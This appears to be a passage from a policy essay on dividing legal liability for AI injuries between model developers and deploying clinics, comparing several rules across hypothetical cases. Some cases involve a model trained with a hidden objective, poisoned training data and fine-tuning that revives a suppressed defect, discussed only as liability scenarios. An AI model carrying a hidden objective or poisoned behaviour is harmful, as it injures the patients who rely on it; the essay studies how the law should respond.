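A patient knows which clinic gave the advice but may not know who trained the model. The publishers in the pirated-books case do know, because they have just won a ruling against the developer. Under the pay-first rule, they could still collect the whole $3 million from one clinic that pays $60,000 a year for the assistant. The clinic would then have to recover the money from a developer the publishers could have pursued themselves.

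The clinic also contributed nothing to the publishers' original loss, since the developer would have pirated the same books without this clinic as a customer. The patient's injury, by contrast, happened because the clinic put the assistant on its website. This is a reason to let patients, but not publishers, collect from the clinic first.

The inquiry-and-notice rule suits the publishers' claim much better. Clinics that asked sensible questions in January would owe nothing until the September ruling, and a court could then give them time to switch models or wait for the developer to buy a licence. The publishers would still get their money from the developer.

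The same rule would work badly for a patient if the developer went bankrupt. A clinic that had made all the right inquiries would owe nothing, and the patient would bear the $500,000 loss. Yet the clinic could have insured against the risk, whereas a patient looking up symptoms online could hardly have been expected to.

A pooled fund has the opposite problem. It could pay an injured patient quickly, but it would make piracy cheaper. Suppose 20 developers share the fund's costs equally, and one of them saves $3 million in licence fees by pirating textbooks. If the fund pays the publishers the $3 million, that developer's share is $150,000. The other 19, including any that bought licences, pay the remaining $2.85 million. To avoid this, the fund would have to recover the full amount from the pirate, and then the publishers might as well sue the pirate directly.

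The stand-in rule gives sensible results for both kinds of claim while the developer is solvent, because the developer pays. But if the developer in the pirated-books case were bankrupt, each of its customers might owe the publishers the full $3 million. Lawmakers who chose this rule would therefore have to limit it to injuries, or at least cap what a customer owes a publisher at the amount the customer saved through the piracy.

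### When nobody can find the developer

Stanciuc reports that at the European Parliament's October debate, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The comparison is less helpful when the manufacturer is unknown.

In the free-weights case, the clinics bear the loss under both the pay-first and stand-in rules, although they couldn't have found the defect. This is harsh, but only they could have chosen a supplier able to pay. If the free model has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 injury each year, it costs the clinics an average of $10,000 a year, which they can compare with the price of a model whose developer would cover the injury.

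The AI LEAD Act contains a version of the stand-in rule. If the developer is insolvent, is outside the court's jurisdiction or can't be held responsible for the harm, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, including its legal costs. The bill would also make foreign developers name an agent in the United States before offering a product there, and the government would publish a register of these agents. A clinic could check the register before downloading a foreign model, which is much easier than looking for a backdoor. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee.

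The main difficulty with the stand-in rule is timing. Under the bill, a court must let the deployer out of the case if the developer has joined it, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay "any likely judgment", provided the deployer isn't liable for its own conduct. The judge may have to estimate the size of the judgment before hearing all the evidence, and predict whether the developer will still have the money when the case ends. If the developer collapses two years later, the patient has to bring a new case against the clinics. The bill pauses the deadline for suing while the first case is running, but by then the clinics may have lost their records or closed.

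A licence could also leave the clinics with the loss even if somebody identified the developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) sets out licence wording that makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model is suitable and has them assume the risks of using it. The wording also requires a company that passes the model on with its own warranty to protect earlier contributors from any resulting claims.

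The pay-first rule would override terms like these. A company that gives away weights to attract customers could reasonably bear that risk, but a volunteer who shared a model for free might owe $500,000. Many volunteers would presumably stop sharing. Lawmakers could exempt volunteers, as the EU's new Directive does, but the clinics would then bear the loss.

The inquiry and notice rule gives no clear answer here, because an anonymous developer can't reply to questions. If an inquiry requires a named supplier, the clinics can't qualify for protection, and they pay. If they only have to read the model's web page, almost anyone can qualify, and the patient gets nothing. Lawmakers would need to settle in advance what counts as an inquiry, and it would be odd to give more protection to clinics that chose a supplier nobody could question.

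### Who controls a downloaded model

*Law at the Speed of AI* treats an AI system built on another company's model as a stack of layers, from the computers at the bottom to the records of what the system did. A register would show which company holds each layer, so a court could hold that company liable if the layer failed. A company would not be responsible for layers it couldn't control just because it owned the finished system. The proposal borrows from the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who analysed ownership as the right to make whatever decisions a contract leaves open.

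Under this rule, the developer of a hosted model pays for the hidden objective, because it trained the weights and is the only company that can change them. In the poisoned-data case, the clinics could send a nurse every message that mentions the remedy after the June warning. They control that safeguard, so they would be responsible for failing to use it in July.

It is harder to say who controls downloaded weights, because the clinics can change them but probably can't find the defect. If control means the power to change a layer, the clinics pay in the free-weights case. If it means having made the layer, the developer is liable but anonymous, so the patient gets nothing. The first definition would also let a developer escape liability for the same defective weights by publishing them instead of hosting them.

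A rule based on control can also reward companies for giving it up. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses the legal scholar Noam Kolt's version of this objection. Under agency law, an operator's liability can depend on how much it controls its agent, so it might avoid liability by failing to control an AI agent. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right afterwards. Those two tests may point to different companies. In the free-weights case, the developer could have prevented the harm, but the clinics have the insurance.

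The paper proposes keeping records, made before an AI system acts, of what its operator authorised it to do. These records would help companies that deal with each other settle who was responsible. But the paper leaves the effect on third parties, such as patients, for later research.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may clarify how carefully a developer must control its own AI agents. It probably won't settle how to divide liability between a developer and a deployer, because it concerns models that OpenAI was developing and testing itself.

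### Fine-tuning that brings a defect back

Suppose the developer's original model understated the urgency of 40 of 1,000 urgent test cases. Safety training reduced this number to 2, and after the clinics' fine-tuning it rose to 20. Hacker and Holweg's comparison test would favor holding the clinics responsible, because the model they received did much better than the one they deployed. But the developer created the underlying problem and may have known that safety training had only suppressed it.

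The 18 extra errors occurred because the fine-tuning stopped the safety training from suppressing the developer's original mistake. Neither the mistake nor the fine-tuning would have caused them alone, so no calculation can divide them between the two companies. Layer control doesn't help much either, because the original training, the safety training and the fine-tuning may all have changed the same weights.

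The companies may also have done the fine-tuning together, with the clinics choosing the examples and the developer running the training and hosting the result. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on protecting models from harmful examples in customers' data, holds the developer completely responsible for safety in this arrangement. Hilbert, by contrast, would reduce the developer's liability and increase the deployer's when the deployer strips out a model's safeguards, though the clinics weakened a safeguard by accident.

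The AI LEAD Act would treat the clinics as a developer only if they made a deliberate change that the original developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The change would also have to alter something basic, such as the product's purpose, function or design. If the developer sells a fine-tuning service, it has presumably authorised ordinary fine-tuning, so the clinics would probably avoid a developer's liability. They might not if they had downloaded the weights under terms that forbade retraining.

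Hilbert also notes that courts can use joint and several liability when they can't separate what each party contributed. That would help the patient more than a precise but unreliable division, because the patient could collect $500,000 from either company and the companies could argue about their shares afterwards. Evidence of which company controlled which layer would still be useful in dividing the shares, especially if a register showed which version the clinics received and what they changed.

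Making both companies liable would give each a reason to take precautions. The clinics could repeat their safety tests after fine-tuning, and the developer could warn customers about problems it had suppressed but not removed. If only the clinics were liable, the developer would have less reason to reveal that the problem had ever existed.

### Shares of fault and how jurors assign them

The own-fault rule is the easiest to defend to a deployer, since careful clinics pay nothing. It fails the patient in the hidden-objective case if the developer was careful too, because the patient then bears the $500,000 loss.

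Colorado's law comes close to this rule for discrimination claims about decisions made from 1 January 2027. Courts will divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law adds no new joint and several liability but leaves existing rules in place. It also protects developers from liability for what Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls "off-label" uses, meaning uses the developer didn't intend, advertise or agree to. If lawmakers copied this protection for injuries, a developer could cite a statement that its model isn't intended for diagnosis, as OpenAI's terms already say, and leave the clinics to pay.

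How jurors divide fault also depends on how they think about AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which included a faked kidnapping and a weight-loss plan. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again among the company that deployed it, the person who used it and the victim.

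In 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than the company. This could especially hurt the patient in the clinics' case, who is both the user and the victim. If jurors moved 10 percentage points of blame from the assistant to the patient, the award would normally fall from $500,000 to $450,000. In the few American states that deny compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, the patient could get nothing.

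Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users jointly liable when they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Joint liability would help a victim when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but it wouldn't restore the share that jurors assigned to the victim. It also wouldn't help in the hidden-objective case, because the clinics were careful.

In the last part of the experiment, participants saw how their percentages would affect what each party paid or received. They rarely changed their answers enough to move a party across a legal threshold. This offers some reassurance to lawmakers who worry that jurors would adjust their findings to defeat a joint liability rule. But the participants worked alone and online, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, and the study didn't treat the developer as a separate party. The researchers think developers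 and deployers can mostly settle their shares by contract, but this is less convincing for a small clinic that has to accept standard terms.

### When a safe harbour rewards paperwork

Inquiry and notice is a safe harbour, so its effects depend on what a deployer must do to qualify. Suppose a clinic can qualify by sending the developer a questionnaire and filing the answers. In the earlier example, each deployer's patients still faced an expected harm of $40,000 after the developer had screened the model's data. A shared test that cost $12,000 would prevent half of that harm, or $20,000, so it is worth running. But a clinic that has already qualified with the questionnaire saves nothing by running the test.

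The clinic could even lose its protection by testing, because a bad result would count as notice. A better rule would require any test that a similar clinic could reasonably afford. It would also protect a clinic that finds a problem and deals with it promptly.

The poisoned-data case raises a similar problem about what counts as notice. If notice means actual knowledge, a clinic that never reads security bulletins would still be protected in July, while one that read the June warning would not. If any public warning counts, a clinic could lose its protection because of a blog post it had no realistic chance of finding.

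In a longer chain, the clinics might read the warning and not realise that it applied to them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the "accountability horizon", Cobbe and colleagues' term for how little companies can see of the chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. Clinics that bought the assistant from a software firm might not recognise the name of the model inside it. Lawmakers could require each company to pass warnings on to its direct customers, and each deployer to keep an address for receiving them. The clinics would then have notice soon after a warning reached that address, even if nobody opened it.

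Deployers have a reason to stay deliberately ignorant of pirated training data too, because a deployer that avoids reading the developer's published summary can say it knew nothing about the books. According to Kochetkov, a European Parliament report proposes that transparency duties about training cover deployers as well as developers. A clinic that had to publish what it knew about its model's training data would find it harder to stay ignorant. But the duty would add little but paperwork if the clinic could comply by copying the developer's summary without reading it.

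### What a fund would pay and who would fill it

Hilbert would normally divide responsibility according to how much each party's deliberate choices shaped the harmful output. He identifies five layers of choices, from the goal the developer sets for training to the duty to respond when the finished system causes harm. He accepts that these shares are hard to prove when different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it.

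Hilbert offers three existing American schemes as possible models. Under the Superfund law on polluted land, a company that contributed to the pollution must pay unless it can show why it shouldn't. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for a fund that compensates people for injuries, using presumptions about what caused them. Nuclear operators must contribute to shared insurance. He proposes these as additions to liability for fault and doesn't work out a complete scheme for AI.

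The vaccine fund shows why patients might like this approach. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar AI fund could pay the patient in the fine-tuning case before anyone had determined which company's training was to blame. Of the seven rules, only this one would guarantee payment in the free-weights case without bankrupting a small clinic.

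But if the fund settles claims without working out which model caused an injury, or why, it can't warn other clinics or charge the right developer. An AI model can change every few months, so the fund would need to investigate some claims even after paying the patient.

How the fund collects its money also matters. Suppose each of 20 developers has models with an expected harm of $10 million and could prevent $8 million of it by spending $2 million on screening. If they share the fund's costs equally, a developer that screens saves only $400,000, because the other 19 get the rest of the benefit, so none of them would screen. Screening would become worthwhile only if the fund charged about 21% of each claim directly to the developer responsible. This requires at least a rough finding about whose model was at fault, which the fund was meant to make unnecessary.

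Anonymous developers wouldn't pay into the fund. If only known developers contributed, their customers would pay higher prices to cover injuries caused by free models, and clinics would have another reason to choose a free one. Charging deployers for each model they use would avoid this, and the fund could charge more for models from anonymous developers.
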